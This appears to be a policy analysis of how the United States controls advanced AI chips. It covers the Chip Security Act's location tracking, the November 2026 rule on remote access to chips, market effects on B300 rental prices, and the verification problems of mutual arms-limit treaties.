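Many smuggled chips are first exported lawfully to a company outside China and then go missing. The Chip Security Act would make such losses easier to notice by having the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods in the draft: data centre inspections, company attestations of where their chips are, and chips that report their own location.

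As of 4 December 2026 the bill was not yet law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH and AI Overwatch Acts, and Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval it needed on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that he had not previously signalled support for the measures. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chances look good, but Nvidia's lobbying kept a similar measure out of last year's defence bill.

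A chip can prove roughly where it is because signals cannot travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server in less than 17 milliseconds, however good its connection:

2 × 2,600 km ÷ 300,000 km per second = 0.017 seconds

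A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so the chip can never seem nearer than it is. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in a computer in Singapore.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could do the tracking, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a reporter's question about this. Foster's account became easier to believe on 30 November, when Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits.

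Location tracking would not stop a state from using chips that smugglers have already delivered. Reporting a location does not switch a chip off, and the state can disconnect it from the internet. An army is unlikely to connect a secret cluster to an American server in any case. But tracking can make future shipments harder. If 500 chips in a Malaysian data centre stop reporting their location, the seller can refuse to supply that customer again. An army can compensate a middleman for a fine, but it will struggle to replace one who could order tens of thousands of chips without raising suspicion.

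Honest customers also have to accept an American monitoring system in their data centres, and some may prefer other chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that the H20 contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down, though no law yet required such a feature.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use Nvidia's best chips without importing any, by renting them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. Tang and Tran call this a path of least resistance around controls on physical chips. American law was poorly suited to stop it. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the official position for nearly twenty years was that providing cloud computing power doesn't count as an export.

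The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, therefore controls the chips and not the service. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The duty also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future chips. Officials will decide applications case by case.

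Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to any customer in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the required reports are filed. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), governments that tolerate evasion may face measures including import restrictions and new licence requirements. These threats put pressure on the country hosting the data centre, which often has much more to lose than a smuggler.

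The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Under Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, 760 H100s would take about 17 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A state that wanted to rent 100,000 H100s without a licence would have to spread them across more than 130 data centres. If it linked those data centres to train one model, the rule would count them together.

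The rule is justified on military grounds, such as the risk of models that help develop weapons or run cyberattacks, but its limit suits companies better than the military-linked buyers in the Chinese procurement records. Northwestern Polytechnical University rented about 16 H200s, and the Joint Logistics Support Force's contract would pay for roughly 210 running for a year. Both are far below the limit of 760, and the chips may have been in China, beyond the rule's reach. A frontier training run would be well over the limit, whatever price an army offered.

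An army could still rent through a company that looks foreign. Data centres have to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a state can set up shell companies more easily than a data centre can investigate them. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the status of past deployments contestable. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the bill of that name would give the Bureau clear authority over rented compute, but the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

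Nvidia had set its own limit a few weeks earlier. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, says it was telling partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave the instruction verbally and for new contracts, and that it was unclear whether it was mandatory. Even a mandatory cap of 49% would be weak, because an operator with 200,000 chips could still rent 98,000 to Chinese companies. Some sellers have gone further since the rule took effect. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, says two people told CNBC that sellers were refusing to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms.

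### The first few weeks

After the rule took effect, data centre owners in Asia soon had chips they could not use as planned. Many of the B300s then put up for sale had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, according to Stan. The president of GPU Mart, an online marketplace, attributed the surge in B300s for sale directly to the rule. A few thousand B300s would be perhaps a tenth of a cluster able to train a frontier model.

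Operators also tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers. Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026) cites figures from Liquid Compute, a start-up that tracks the market, showing that the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 much higher, at $10.85, but also reports a fall, while rents for the B200, H100 and H200 rose. The two prices are too far apart for either to be reliable, but a fall in B300 rents alone fits the account that operators were seeking new customers for chips meant for Chinese ones.

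Over the same weeks, prices and rents in China rose. If Chinese companies could still rent freely in Malaysia, they would have taken the spare capacity there and pushed its price up. Instead, the two markets moved apart, as they should under a working limit on quantity. But some of the fall in rents came before the rule, and existing operators have until February to get licences. Demand elsewhere remains strong, since new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive.

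Malaysia told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the rule, and Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. These countries lose business so that the United States can restrain China. Leaving thousands of B300s without customers in Asia is also dangerous, because some owners may sell to smugglers.

### Limits on both sides

Governments want chips partly because their rivals have them. Suppose an army needs 2,000 chips for its own purposes and wants another eight for every ten that its rival has. If the rival follows the same rule, both end up with 10,000 chips, because 2,000 + 0.8 × 10,000 = 10,000. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races in much this way in the 1930s.

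| Situation | Rival's chips | Chips the army wants | Chips it may have | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 10,000 | Any number | 0 |
| Limit on the army only | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Limit on both | 4,000 | 5,200 | 4,000 | 1,200 |

A higher price changes none of these numbers if the army ignores price. An export control on the army alone leaves it 6,000 chips short of what it wants, and it will pay smugglers for them. If both sides accept the same limit, the shortfall is only 1,200 chips, so cheating is worth less to each of them.

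Treaty limits can work for weapons that states could easily afford. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships, and the Americans gave up several they had already begun to build. Japan left the system in 1936, when its leaders decided that they wanted a bigger navy more than they wanted limits on the others.

The table may understate the temptation to cheat. If a few thousand extra chips could give an army a decisive lead, a secret cluster would be worth more when the rival has only 4,000 chips than when it has 10,000, so the agreement would increase the incentive to cheat. A limit also does not reduce the 2,000 chips that each army wants regardless of what its rival has. Neither side will keep to a limit for long unless it can check what the other is doing.

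Frontier-scale data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide, so a limit on very large clusters would be much easier to verify than the registration rule in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which starts at 16 H100s. An inspector might find a building the size of an aircraft hangar in a satellite photograph, but 20 servers fit in a basement.

Verification is hardest at military sites, because inspectors who see what an army's computers are doing may learn its plans. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a monitoring processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check that the chip's work follows agreed rules without revealing that work. They discuss the risks of military AI and consider versions that would cover either a few high-risk sites or all the chips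 that matter for AI. A rival's engineers would have to trust the processor's design and every factory that made it, which would be hard for an army to accept.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain each other even without a treaty. If one government seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage its data centres or even bomb them. This threat applies to military programmes, and a bigger chip budget does not protect against it. But it depends on rivals judging correctly how advanced a secret programme is, and a mistake could start a war.

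### Making a rival pay more

A government could also decide that a high price is useful because money spent on chips can't be spent on missiles. On this view, the grey market is partly a success. A Chinese army that bought 5,000 B300 servers at $3 million each would pay about $2.45 million more per server than an American buyer, or about $12 billion more in total. That is 4% of China's military spending in 2024, though some of the money would stay with Chinese middlemen.

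Restricting chip sales to China would cost the United States fairly little at the moment. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, so the company can probably sell elsewhere what it doesn't sell to China. This will change if the shortage ends.

Making a rival hide its work is a less promising way to drain its budget. Rahman estimates that secrecy triples the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. That would add about $50 million, which China's armed forces spend in under two hours. The added cost rises with the size of the run, but so does the chance that someone notices the building.

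The larger problem is that the money goes to smugglers. A gap of $2.45 million per server leaves them plenty for bribes, and a trade this profitable attracts new smugglers to replace those that prosecutors catch. The trade may also help other armies. Stan reports that one Shenzhen vendor says he also sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians, so the profits from Chinese customers help keep open a shop that other sanctioned countries use.

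High prices for smuggled chips also let Huawei charge more for its own, so some of the money the Chinese state was meant to lose goes to the industry that could make the controls irrelevant. A government that wants to drain a rival's budget would do better to raise the price of something the rival can't soon make for itself. Chipmaking tools fit this description better than finished chips, but a stronger reason to charge a high price for them is also a stronger reason to refuse to sell them at all.

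### The armies of the countries that write the rules

None of the American measures limits the American armed forces. The Chip Security Act would track chips that leave the country, and the remote-access rule concerns customers from China and other countries under an arms embargo, so neither covers a cluster the Pentagon buys in Texas. The EU's AI Act also excludes military systems.

That makes sense for governments that want to stay ahead of China, but Chinese planners still count American clusters when deciding how many chips they need. In the example, an army whose rival keeps 10,000 chips still wants 10,000 of its own. Beijing sees the November rule as hostile and has threatened countermeasures.

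The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could achieve its purpose only if its members' armed forces also obeyed the cap. Aarne and Petrie's broadest version would put monitors on military chips too. Belfield's plan is less restrictive, because the United States and its allies would keep training frontier models together. Including American forces would mean letting Chinese inspectors, or hardware that China trusts, into American military data centres. None of the three bills heading for the defence package would allow this.
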